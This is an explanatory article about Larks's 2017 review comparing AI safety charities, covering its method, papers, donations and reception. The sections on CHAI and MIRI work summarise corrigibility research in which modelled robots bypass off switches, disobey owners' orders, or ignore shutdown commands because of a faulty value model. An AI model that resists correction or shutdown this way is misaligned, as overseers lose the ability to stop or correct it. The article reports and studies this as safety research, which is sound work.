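# Larks's 2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison

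## What was the 2017 review, and how did it judge an organisation?

"2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison" is a long blog post by a donor who writes as Larks. In it, Larks reviews a year of research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, compares each organisation's output with its spending, and chooses where to donate. Larks published it on 20 December 2017 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Larks then cross-posted it, on request, to LessWrong, a site about reasoning and AI.

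The post deals with existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. It gives a section to each of six organisations working on that risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley does mathematics. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) have wider remits. AI Impacts works mostly on when AI will reach various levels of ability. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, works mostly on machines that learn what people value.

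The 2017 review was the second post in Larks's yearly series, and the dates are easy to confuse. The first post came out in December 2016 and covers research from that year, but its original title and web address contain 2017. The second came out in December 2017, but its old address contains 2018.

Larks likened the review to the work of GiveWell, which compares global health charities, or of a securities analyst, who assesses companies for investors, and knew of nobody else doing this for AI risk. For the 2016 edition, Larks had found two earlier assessments, each of a single charity. The foundation Open Philanthropy had examined MIRI at length and given it $500,000, but Larks complained that it hadn't compared MIRI with any other group. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, had publicly explained why he gave to MIRI. But he could hardly give to his own employer, so his choice was poor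 evidence on whether MIRI or FHI was the better place to donate.

Open Philanthropy's staff also published suggestions for individual donors each winter, warning that these would persuade only people who already trusted the adviser. For 2016 Daniel Dewey, the foundation's specialist on AI risk, wrote short cases for MIRI and FHI. He wrote that MIRI could use money immediately and added intellectual variety to the field, though the foundation had strong reservations about its past research. Neither case compares a year's papers with a year's spending. In the late 2017 list, the entry for MIRI only referred readers to the 2016 one, and Dewey's first suggestion was the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations managed by his colleague Nick Beckstead. Beckstead advised donors who knew a better judge than themselves to let that person allocate the money, and to give to the same fund if they thought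 that person was Beckstead.

Beckstead was also a grant officer at the foundation, and Larks thought he was probably the most important funder in the field. Larks considered Beckstead the better informed of the two of them, but still didn't want the field's vitality to depend on one person. Several people shaped the foundation's grants, however. *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, from Coefficient Giving (the foundation's later name), assigned all of Dewey's working time to the cause, along with part of the time of Beckstead, Helen Toner and the plan's author. They all still worked for one foundation, and one of them ran the obvious fund for small donors.

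Larks also had personal ties to the charities. The post disclosed that Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had volunteered very briefly at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, and had once applied for a job at FHI. Larks had friends at five of the six organisations, all but GCRI, and told readers who worried about bias to mark GCRI up, but added that having no friends there also meant knowing less about it. Larks's only financial tie to the organisations was as a donor. MIRI, CSER, GCRI and AI Impacts each saw a draft of the section about them before publication, which probably caught some errors and may have softened a sentence or two.

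### From a year of papers to a donation

Larks first collected papers from December 2016 to late 2017, shifting the window back a month because the December 2017 papers were not yet out. The bibliography has about sixty items, including papers on microscopy and off-road driving that the text never discusses. Larks then read the papers, usually writing a few sentences of judgement on each, and finally compared each organisation's output with its budget.

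That comparison gives average cost-effectiveness, or what an organisation has achieved per dollar spent so far. A donor needs marginal cost-effectiveness, or what one more dollar would achieve, and the two can differ. A group may have done excellent work at low cost and still have little room for funding, meaning it couldn't put much more money to good use. So Larks finished by looking at how fast a group planned to grow, what the large funders had already promised it, and whether anyone was offering to match donations, since these might raise or lower the marginal figure.

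GiveWell can count years of life and an analyst can count profits, but AI safety research has no common unit, because nobody can measure how far a theorem lowers the chance of catastrophe. The 2016 edition explains Larks's method at greater length. Larks described there asking, for example, how much a paper added to the understanding of the strategic situation, or how much progress it made on the moral uncertainty an advanced AI would face. Larks rated technical results highly because later results can build on them and mainstream researchers respect them, and rated surveys of open problems lower because a new survey tends to replace the last one. Larks put no numbers on these judgements, and in 2017 admitted having again "failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

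Larks judged organisations rather than individual researchers. In 2016 Larks described the alternative as finding whoever wrote the best paper and sending that person the money. Larks preferred to hold institutions to account, and argued that if only talent mattered, it would make little difference which institution employed it. This approach leaves good work from outside the charities uncredited. A paper on training AI from human preferences, possibly Larks's favourite of 2017, came from staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, and neither company has a section in the review. Joint papers were also hard to credit. Larks's rule was to give most of the credit to the first author's organisation, to favour existential-risk groups over universities when an author belonged to both, and otherwise to use judgement.

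Larks judged organisations almost entirely by their papers, partly because papers are easier to measure. Interest in AI safety had grown a great deal during the year, but it was hard to tell which group had caused the growth. Larks also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work persuades them where popular or political campaigns don't. Larks gave workshops no separate credit, reasoning that a useful workshop ought to lead to papers, which Larks could then read. This approach leaves out much of what some of these groups existed to do. CSER had presented to the House of Lords. The Future of Life Institute had run a large grant programme to draw academics into the field, and Larks could see that more academics had joined but not how many had joined because of the grants. The review gives the careers charity 80,000 Hours a single sentence.

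Larks also reviewed only finished papers. When asked for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to posts on its research forum, in particular three that pose and then solve a problem about how agents in a game can stably model one another. Larks considered these work in progress and declined to review them until MIRI wrote them up. Outsiders can't evaluate scattered forum posts, which hurts newcomers to the field as well as donors. Larks acknowledged that this rule greatly affected the assessment of MIRI, which had "something of a 'down year'" judged on papers alone but would look far more productive, and may even have sped up since 2016, if the posts were counted. The twelve-month window also counted against MIRI, because its most admired recent result dated from 2016 and Larks had already credited it that year.

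Judging by past output favours old organisations over new ones, and Larks defended that with a comparison from finance. A start-up first raises money from people who know the founders well, and sells shares to the public only after it has a record that strangers can check. Larks argued that charities should likewise rely on close acquaintances in their early years and on less expert donors later. The 2016 edition adds that several new groups had started with endowments large enough for a few years' work. If they produced little with that, more money would probably not have helped, and if they produced a lot, donors could fund them later. (Larks allowed for an exception where a group needs some critical mass, so that $6 million buys a working team and $5.9 million doesn't.) The comparison with finance is slightly weak because an early investor who backs the right start-up gets rich and an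 early donor doesn't, so there is less reason to expect close acquaintances to fund a new charity.

The last criterion, and the one that weighed most in some of the verdicts, was replaceability, meaning how likely it is that someone else would have done the same work anyway. In 2016 Larks asked of each paper whether AI researchers with no concern for safety would have written it. Larks never used figures, but an invented example shows the reasoning. If one paper is worth 10 units and has an 80 per cent chance of appearing without the charity, funding it adds 2 units. If another is worth 4 and has a 10 per cent chance, funding it adds 3.6. The test favours unusual research such as MIRI's agent foundations, its mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, decide, and reason about itself. It also explains why Larks disapproved when MIRI announced in 2016 that it would do more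 machine learning, a subject that mainstream researchers could take up (though Larks granted that they mostly hadn't). But the test doesn't measure how much the work is worth. Perhaps nobody else is doing it because it leads nowhere, and Larks conceded in 2016 that FHI's research seemed more likely to be useful than MIRI's, while rating MIRI's harder to replace.

All of these rules depended on Larks's own reading, done around a day job that left less time than the year before. When Larks didn't understand a paper, the judgement was more tentative. For example, Larks wrote that a paper by Vadim Kosoy on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements seemed impressive and that "I didn't really understand it".

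### One paper under the method

Larks did understand the paper by Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and called it neat. It starts from two parties, perhaps two states or a couple buying a household robot, who want to own one AI between them. They want different things, and they also hold different beliefs about the world. Critch looked for policies that nobody could improve for one party without making them worse for the other, which economists call Pareto optimal. For parties who agree about the facts, the economist John Harsanyi had already found the form of the answer: take each side's utility function (a numerical score for how much it wants each outcome), add the two with fixed weights, and maximise the sum. Critch proved that fixed weights are no longer enough once beliefs differ. At each step the machine should choose the action that maximises

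w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the parties agreed at the start. P₁ is the probability the first party assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's past actions. E₁ is how well the action would serve the first party, judged by that party's beliefs after updating on those observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second party.

The proof is short. The machine can pick at random between policies, so the pairs of expected payoffs it can deliver to the two parties form a convex shape, and every point on the efficient edge maximises some weighted sum of the two payoffs. That sum is also the machine's expected payoff in an imaginary world where a weighted coin, tossed once at the start, settles both which party is right about the facts and whose wishes count. Neither party has to believe in the coin. An optimal machine in that world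 uses Bayes' rule to keep updating its probability for how the coin fell, and each update changes the weights.

Suppose two parties have equal weights, and the first gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.3. If the event happens, the rule multiplies each party's weight by its probability, giving 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, then scales the results to add up to one, giving weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second such event, with the same predictions, changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. The ratio of the better forecaster's weight to the other's triples each time, and the rule sets no minimum weight.

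Larks found this conclusion surprising and took it as "something of a reductio" of the assumption that each party values the deal by its present beliefs. Larks thought a sensible negotiator would want the AI to learn about the world and use what it learned to serve that negotiator's values better, and would never ask for an AI that ignored the negotiator once it found the negotiator's beliefs were wrong. If the AI will be smarter than the negotiator, the negotiator should be glad when it declines to do things that the negotiator wrongly thinks are helpful.

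A commenter on the EA Forum replied that the result is quite intuitive if the deal is seen as a bet. Suppose Alice is convinced that the Alpha Centauri system has more than ten planets, Bob is convinced it has fewer, and each knows the other's view and thinks it foolish. An AI that will favour Alice if she is right and Bob if he is right looks like an excellent deal to both. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the paper, gives a more everyday example. Two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 may have no decision that depends on the answer, but they may still bet $100 on it, and whoever holds the stakes then has to care about the date.

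The worked example supports the commenter's point. If the first event had not happened, the weights would have become 0.125 and 0.875. The first party gives the event a 90 per cent chance, so it expects an average weight of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. The second party gives it a 30 per cent chance and expects 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, also about 0.69, so both sign the agreement expecting more than half the weight.

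In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot dividing the cake will see red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see green. If the robot splits the cake whatever the colour, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 27. No fixed weighting of their interests can match that, because the colour doesn't affect how a robot with fixed weights values each division. If the weights are nearly equal, it always halves the cake, and if they are lopsided, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At the tipping points between, where the robot is indifferent, one of the two still expects no more than 20.

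Part of Larks's complaint remains valid despite the reply. Critch's machine updates each party's beliefs on everything it observes, but it never replaces them with better ones, as an owner who expects the machine to be wiser would want. However, the theorem does not describe such owners. Critch assumes that the two sides know each other's opinions and have stopped changing their own in response, and calls this assumption critical. If the two sides' beliefs agree, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's rule applies again. The disagreement is therefore about whether people bargaining over a powerful AI would keep relying on their own forecasts. Larks accepted that well-informed states might, and that the hope of getting the better of a rival could even help to avert an arms race, which is close to what Critch had in mind. Critch and Russell add the practical concern that the parties must still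 be willing to honour the contract after its hidden bets have been settled.

Larks's entry on this is one paragraph long and gives no score. It also shows how Larks applied the rule on credit. The first version of the paper lists Critch's affiliations as MIRI and CHAI, and the version with Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder, lists only the University of California, Berkeley. Larks filed the paper under MIRI.

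### The hidden verdict

Larks gave the final decision in rot13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places, so that "charity" becomes "punevgl". A second shift of 13 restores the text, and free tools do this in a moment, so the cipher only keeps readers from seeing the answer by accident. Larks wanted them to reach their own conclusions first. The 2016 edition had ended the same way. The cipher also fits Larks's wish that the field not rely on one person's judgement, even Larks's own. But the paragraphs just before it praise some groups so plainly that an attentive reader could make a fair guess at the decision without decoding it.

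## What did it conclude about each organisation, and where did Larks give?

Larks announced significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts in the encoded last lines of the 2017 review, but didn't give amounts. The table gives Larks's findings on all six organisations, with the figures from the post.

| Organisation | Work | 2017 spending or budget | Need for money | Larks's verdict |
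|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision | About $1.9m | Aims to spend $3.5m in 2019; one foundation plans to pay about half its budget | Almost irreplaceable but hard for outsiders to judge; significant donation |
| FHI | Wide-ranging research on humanity's future | Not given | Not discussed | None, at FHI's own request |
| CHAI | Machines that learn what people value | Not given | Not seeking more | Good research and a promising team; no donation this year |
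| GCRI | Strategy and policy on several catastrophic risks | About $117,000 | US government grants have ended | Very productive for its size; significant donation |
| CSER | Several existential risks, including AI | About £750,000, a bit less than half of it on AI | Must raise money before its grants run out in 2019 | Now publishing, but much of its work is hard to credit; no donation |
| AI Impacts | Forecasts of AI progress | About $60,000 | Would hire more part-time researchers | Much more output than in 2016; small donation |

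The LessWrong copy still gives CSER's budget as $750,000, which is about a quarter too low at the exchange rate of the time.

### MIRI

Larks saw MIRI's research as a long-shot bet. It pays off only if MIRI's unusual view of the strategic situation is correct, but if it is, hardly anyone else would do the work. Despite the announced move towards machine learning, Larks found that MIRI's published papers had changed less than expected. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) gives part of the reason. MIRI had cut back its machine learning agenda after finding it less tractable than its other work, and the researchers on it had moved to other projects. (It had also begun new research built around programming, little of which it published.)

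The review discusses six MIRI papers. Larks thought they mostly restated older work, except for those by Critch and Kosoy and one by Ryan Carey on switching machines off. One of the restatements was an easier version of *Logical Induction*, the 2016 paper that had most impressed Larks. *Logical Induction* gives a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements by imagining a market in bets on them whose prices no trader can exploit for long. The other two restatements, *Functional Decision Theory* and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presented ideas about rational choice that MIRI had been developing for years. Larks considered clearer explanations useful, since *Logical Induction* was rather dense, but less impressive than new results.

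Larks anticipated that MIRI would defend its uncredited forum posts by saying that academic publishing is slow and that it exists to do what universities can't, but argued that MIRI could skip peer review and still write papers. Without papers, Larks warned, MIRI's work might become "increasingly illegible from the outside", however valuable it was.

MIRI later scored its public research from 1 to 5, and the scores don't suggest that work in the forum posts made 2017 a faster year than 2016. Decision theory scored 3 in both years, and work on delegating safely to other agents scored 4 in both. The score for work on how a reasoner can model a world that contains the reasoner fell from 5 in 2016 to 2 in 2017.

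The budget figures came from the year-end appeal by MIRI (2017). MIRI planned to hire about ten new research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its spending to rise from $1.9m in 2017 to $2.8m in 2018 and $3.5m in 2019. It ended up spending just under $2.1m in 2017, and MIRI (2018) reported that spending had reached $3.5m one year earlier than planned. In the 2017 appeal, MIRI also told long-time supporters that, because its reserves were so healthy, this might be a better year than usual to help other projects, though it didn't know of a better use for the money than MIRI itself.

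Much of that financial health came from a three-year grant of $3.75m. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very favourable review of *Logical Induction* by an outstanding machine learning researcher. The foundation had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a stronger case that the work might turn out to be extremely valuable. One critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that the foundation's next assessment would be no more favourable than its last, and paid after losing the bet.

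The foundation said it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. If it paid half of whatever MIRI spent, every dollar from another donor would bring in a second one. Larks mentioned this reading but saw "clearly game-theoretic problems" with it. Larks didn't explain them, but the grant's terms suggest what they were. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) says the foundation would pay $1.25m a year, half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could use, provided MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere. After that, a further donation brought in nothing extra unless the foundation chose to raise its share. On MIRI's planned budgets, $1.25m would cover about 45 per cent of spending in 2018 and 36 per cent in 2019.

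Each side may also hold back in the hope that the other will pay. After the foundation's first grant in 2016, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, reported that MIRI had received about $1.02m from other sources, less than the $1.6m to $2m it had planned on. Soares didn't know why, but worried that donors might be relying on the foundation to fund MIRI. Larks saw the grant as evidence of MIRI's quality for anyone who trusted the foundation's process, but also as a reason to give elsewhere for anyone who thought extra money would do less good once MIRI had a few million dollars. A separate offer to match up to $1m of donations counted in MIRI's favour.

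### FHI and CHAI

FHI asked to be left out, which Larks regretted because FHI had published an impressive amount and would have been a strong candidate. Larks still praised two of its papers. In *Trial without Error*, William Saunders and colleagues had a person block a game-playing program's disastrous moves, then trained a second program to take over the blocking. Larks was most impressed that they concluded the method wouldn't scale, since researchers rarely publish negative results. The other paper tries to explain why nobody has seen alien civilisations. If the explanation is right, the fact that we haven't seen any is no evidence that AI is safe.

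CHAI had enough money, so Larks covered only two of its papers, both on corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which that reason disappears. In the paper, a robot is considering an action without knowing how valuable it would be to the robot's owner. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the owner to allow it or switch the robot off.

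Suppose the robot's action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for the owner to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner blocks the bad case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the owner is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the owner.

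The result is weaker if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner in the example chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and the robot does better to bypass the switch once e passes one third. A robot certain that the action is worth 10 would bypass an owner who ever made mistakes. Sometimes people want this, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use.

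*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that learns what its owner wants from a series of orders. With an accurate model of the owner, it can do better than a robot that follows every order, because people sometimes order things that don't serve them. But it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right. In simulations, a robot whose model left out things the owner cared about disobeyed too much, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, and still did better than one that always obeyed. As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot obey for a trial period, compare the orders with what its own model would have recommended, and keep obeying permanently if the two don't match.

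Larks found both papers thoughtful, but neither showed that corrigibility comes "naturally", at least not as strongly as people would need. MIRI had supported a reply to them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when the machine's model of human values contains a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework in which a machine works out a person's goals from that person's behaviour.)

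In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the owner's preference. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has flipped a sign, so that the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54. A robot with this bug takes the risky action whatever the owner orders. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5 per cent of all cases, which lowers the owner's average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the owner loses on average under any strategy. An off switch doesn't help, because under the faulty scoring carrying on is worth at least 2 and stopping is worth 0.

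Carey then tried some repairs. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the switch raises the owner's expected result to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid situations in which someone could press it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. Setting the reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off.

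Larks agreed that any AI's model of human values would very likely be wrong somewhere, but doubted that the examples added much to the argument. The robot assumes that people choose wrongly by accident less than 1 per cent of the time, so a shutdown order should be very strong evidence, yet the robot seems to ignore it. Carey replied in the comments that this was more or less the point, because a machine learns only about the variables its designers gave it, and here the error lay outside those variables. Carey also admitted that the presentation could be better.

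The arithmetic supports Carey. Under the faulty scoring, shutting down is a mistake whichever preference the owner has, so the robot can explain the order only as an accident. Because that accident is equally likely under either preference, the robot learns nothing about the owner's preference from the order. Larks's intuition is right for a robot that allows for a bug. If such a robot starts by giving a 1 per cent chance that stopping is the right choice, a single shutdown order raises that chance above one half.

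Carey thought engineers would need extreme foresight to build a machine that is uncertain about everything it might have wrong, and preferred a small shutdown module that they could verify separately from the rest of the system. The trial period wouldn't catch every error, because a robot that can't tell two actions apart may seem to predict its owner perfectly while always performing the worse one. Larks found this argument interesting.

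*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagree over whether the behaviour of these uncertain machines is desirable or a flaw. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Carey's result as a warning that designers must specify the uncertainty properly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone when the human is imperfectly rational, though Carey's example shows that uncertainty isn't enough by itself.

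### GCRI, CSER and AI Impacts

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett ran GCRI, and Larks discussed six of their pieces from 2017. Larks found Baum's survey of every known project to build general AI very informative and noticed no real mistakes, but wanted it to separate serious contenders such as DeepMind from much weaker groups. In another paper, Baum pointed out that programmers who want an AI to learn human values must still choose whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and concluded that they might as well pick an ethical system directly. Larks wasn't fully convinced, because averaging many people's views might come close to the right answer even if nobody could check it, but liked the discussion of whose values should count.

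Larks was less enthusiastic about the other four. Barrett had developed an elaborate method for valuing information about catastrophes but applied it to only a few measures against nuclear war and comet impacts. Two pieces were general introductions, one written for a colloquium whose audience was probably worried already. The last called for a truce between people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with its long-term dangers, and Larks couldn't see why either side would agree to it. Even so, Larks called GCRI's spending "shockingly low considering their productivity". Spending had fallen from its 2016 level of about $170,000, apparently because grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had ended.

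CSER had a much larger budget and fewer papers. Larks discussed three papers on the foundations of decision theory by CSER researcher Yang Liu, two of them written with co-authors. Larks considered the topic of two of the papers valuable for AI safety, though oddly neither mentioned CSER. The third argued that people have no definite degree of belief about what they will do while they are still deciding. Larks objected that anyone forced to bet on their own choice would accept some odds and refuse others, and wasn't sure how the question related to AI safety. CSER also had Mandarin speakers who could reach Chinese researchers, which Larks thought might be important.

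Larks repeated a complaint from 2016 that CSER had gone several years without putting any research online. An early employee objected in the comments. Until autumn 2015 this person had been CSER's only employee, working part-time, and had spent the time raising money, planning research and organising lectures. The first researcher arrived that autumn, so CSER had been doing research for only about a year at the time of the 2016 review, and papers from people new to the field take longer than that to get through peer review. This is a good answer to the charge of several idle years. The early work had also contributed to a £10m award from the Leverhulme Trust to set up another AI research centre in Cambridge, for which Larks had given CSER much of the credit in 2016. But that money went to a different organisation, and the commenter offered donors no new papers to judge CSER by.

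AI Impacts' main achievement in 2017 was a survey, led by its founder, Katja Grace, of hundreds of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people. Most of the researchers found the argument for catastrophic risk somewhat plausible but doubted that anyone could do much about it in the short term. Asian researchers expected human-level AI considerably sooner than Americans did. Larks thought the survey would help anyone whose plans depended on when advanced AI would arrive, and would also show that concern about AI was a respectable, mainstream position. Open Philanthropy first supported the group in December 2016 and renewed that support with $100,000 over two years, enough to cover most of its annual budget of around $60,000.

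### The donations

Dividing each group's 2017 spending by the number of its pieces that Larks discussed gives a rough cost per paper. MIRI spent $1.9m and had six pieces, or about $317,000 each. GCRI spent $117,000 and also had six, or $19,500 each, so a MIRI paper cost about sixteen times as much. A stricter count leaves that ratio unchanged, because excluding the three GCRI pieces that are mostly about other risks or catastrophes in general doubles GCRI's figure to $39,000, and excluding MIRI's three restatements doubles MIRI's too.

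Larks didn't do this calculation, and a donor who relied on it would have given MIRI nothing. It counts GCRI's general introductions the same as new mathematics, though Larks valued the mathematics more. MIRI's budget also paid for the forum research, and Larks took that research as a sign that MIRI was still working. Replaceability was another reason to favour MIRI, since GCRI's research was closer to the mainstream.

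The ratio is also an average, and another $100,000 would nearly have doubled GCRI's budget without necessarily doubling its output. In 2016 Larks had suspected that very small groups lose some of their advantages as they grow, such as founders who will work for little or nothing. Larks concluded then that the best groups to fund were either very small or relatively large. The 2017 donations fit that pattern, and CSER's size fell between the two.

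In 2016, Larks decided to give to both MIRI and FHI, leaning towards MIRI, with a smaller donation to GCRI. In 2017, FHI's request removed it from the main recipients, and GCRI moved up after a prolific year on a shrinking budget. AI Impacts had told Larks in 2016 that it needed no more money, but by 2017 it could use some. MIRI kept its place without a new paper to match *Logical Induction*, so Larks donated less because of what MIRI had published that year than because Larks believed nobody else would do its work.

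## How did donors receive it?

Readers praised the 2017 review, but no commenter named a donation it had changed. The post has 43 points and 17 comments on the EA Forum. Of the fifty posts published there between 14 November and 23 December 2017, only three scored higher, and they were about human rights in North Korea, mental health and managing people. MIRI's fundraising appeal, posted there on 1 December, has 6 points.

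A LessWrong moderator promoted the post for its valuable topic, the amount of information it contained, its good references, and its use of rot13 to hide personal opinions. Another reader offered to pay Larks a small sum for the work. This reader had already made the year's main donations, but thought that somebody should compare the charities and that payment might encourage it. Larks was honoured, and the two continued the conversation in private.

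The review reached its largest audience on 9 January 2018, as the first item in the EA Newsletter, which went to 50,395 subscribers. This was too late for donors who give at the end of December. The editors added that the "2017 version" was the most upvoted post in the EA Forum's history, but they meant the 2016 edition, which according to a commenter was tied with another post.

Giving Compass, a website that connects donors with reading and local projects, reprinted part of Larks's conclusion. The excerpt includes the praise for MIRI and GCRI but stops just before Larks's encoded decision about where to donate.

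Most of the comments on the EA Forum were thanks, corrections or questions about particular papers. Two donors described their own giving. One had given to GCRI the year before and to MIRI this time. This donor broadly agreed with Larks, but said they chose MIRI because they had enjoyed working there. The other responded to Larks's question about whether readers would like a year-round blog. They said they would read it, but they gave only once a year, so posts in the giving season had more effect on their donations.

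A third reader had copied out most of the post and still wasn't sure how to use it. One idea was to change Larks's assumptions, for example by supposing that outreach to the general public does more good than harm, and see which conclusions still held. This is close to what Larks wanted from readers.

Some commenters wanted wider coverage. A researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, asked Larks to include FRI the following year. Another commenter asked whether Larks had counted the prolific Roman Yampolskiy under GCRI, and a third, who had written one of the reviewed papers, suggested a second paper that builds on *Logical Induction*. Omissions matter when a reviewer compares output with budgets, because a missing paper makes a charity look less productive for its budget than it is.

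### The case for GCRI

A commenter at FHI and CSER made the fullest argument for funding GCRI. They first made it in a comment on the 2016 edition, and in 2017 they repeated it and said it held even more strongly.

The commenter repeated Larks's point that GCRI did useful work on very little money, but also described help that doesn't appear in a list of papers. Seth Baum and Dave Denkenberger of GCRI had shared their expertise generously, and Baum had introduced people at FHI and CSER to specialists in neighbouring fields such as biosecurity and risk analysis. GCRI was also bringing in new people, and one of its research associates had given one of the best-received talks at a recent conference.

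The commenter also argued that a small donor's money would make more difference at GCRI because it was less likely than some of the larger groups to win major grants. GCRI had never had a bigger, more secure budget, and the commenter was curious to see what it could do with one. Funding it would therefore be partly an experiment that other donors could learn from. By 2017 its staff could plan only a short way ahead, which limited the work they could take on.

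GCRI's later description of its finances supports this. GCRI had run for several years on $100,000 to $150,000 a year and used up its funds each year. Baum often worked for well below the market rate, and GCRI's other two leaders, Tony Barrett and Robert de Neufville, spent most of their time on jobs unrelated to global catastrophes. Baum blamed the shortage partly on funders who pay for work on a single risk, since GCRI specialises in working across several, and partly on himself for not always having been a very capable fundraiser.

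GCRI's budget may be small because donors overlooked the organization, or because they considered it and weren't persuaded. The commenter's praise is some evidence that donors overlooked it, since the commenter had worked with GCRI's staff and had no obvious reason to send donors their way.

### Should Larks have split the money?

A LessWrong commenter objected that the decision made no sense because someone was offering to match donations to MIRI but not to GCRI. The commenter argued that a donor who liked both should give only to MIRI now and only to GCRI next time.

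Suppose a donor has $10,000 a year for two years, and gifts to MIRI are matched one-to-one in the first year only. If the donor splits the money evenly between MIRI and GCRI each year, MIRI gets $15,000 in total, including a $5,000 match, and GCRI gets $10,000. If the donor instead gives everything to MIRI in the first year and everything to GCRI in the second, MIRI gets $20,000, including a $10,000 match, and GCRI still gets $10,000.

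However, GCRI has to wait a year for $5,000, and it relied on funding from year to year. The gain to MIRI also depends on whether the matching was counterfactual, meaning that the money wouldn't have reached MIRI unless others gave first. Let p be the chance that the matching was counterfactual, and let w be the share of its value that a dollar loses by reaching GCRI a year late. For a donor who thinks a dollar does equal good at either charity, taking turns gains 5,000 × p and loses 5,000 × w, so it is better whenever p is greater than w. If the delay wastes a fifth of the money's value, taking turns is better when the chance that the matching was counterfactual is above 20 per cent. The objection is therefore a good one unless the match was very doubtful.

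It is very doubtful that the match was counterfactual. Larks had called it only "somewhat plausibly counterfactually valid", and had described the whole $1m as available for MIRI. According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge* (2017), the professional poker players Dan Smith, Martin Crowley and Tom Crowley were offering that sum to ten charities together, and MIRI could receive at most $300,000. Donors had reached that limit by 27 December, a week after Larks's post, and kept giving. An extra $5,000 before the limit was reached would therefore almost certainly have used up the match a little sooner without adding to it. That puts p close to zero, and GCRI would have waited a year for nothing. A donor couldn't have known this on 20 December, but a fixed limit at a popular charity was a reason to suspect it.

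The objection also depends on the match not being repeated. In December 2018 Larks reported another matching offer for MIRI, from a drive run by the same fundraising group that had worked with the poker players. If gifts to MIRI are matched one-to-one in both years, splitting yields $20,000 for MIRI and $10,000 for GCRI, the same as taking turns. A donor who always gives where there is a match would also choose MIRI again in the second year, and might never give to GCRI. By then Larks had come to regard matching schemes for a single charity as "somewhat dishonest", despite having once funded one.

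### Did the review move any money?

MIRI had its best fundraiser to date that December. Its *Fundraising success* (2018) reports $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest of its three targets. More than half came from three sources. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970, the cryptocurrency enthusiast Christian Calderon gave $367,575, and the poker players gave $300,000. Calderon had given before Larks's post came out.

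Anyone who followed Larks's example was more likely to be among the 117 people who each gave between $500 and $50,000, for a total of about $745,000. MIRI didn't report what prompted their gifts. It had counted 137 donors by mid-December, so another 221 gave in the second half of the month, when the review was new. But the matching offer was also open for most of that time, and many people wait until the end of the year to give.

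MIRI did credit one blog post with raising money, but it was by Jacob Falkovich, who had offered to match readers' donations. In mid-December, MIRI thanked him for the post, which had plausibly brought in over $27,000 that week, including his match. Falkovich had to find out who gave so that he could match their donations, which Larks had no need to do after only explaining a decision and leaving readers to make their own.

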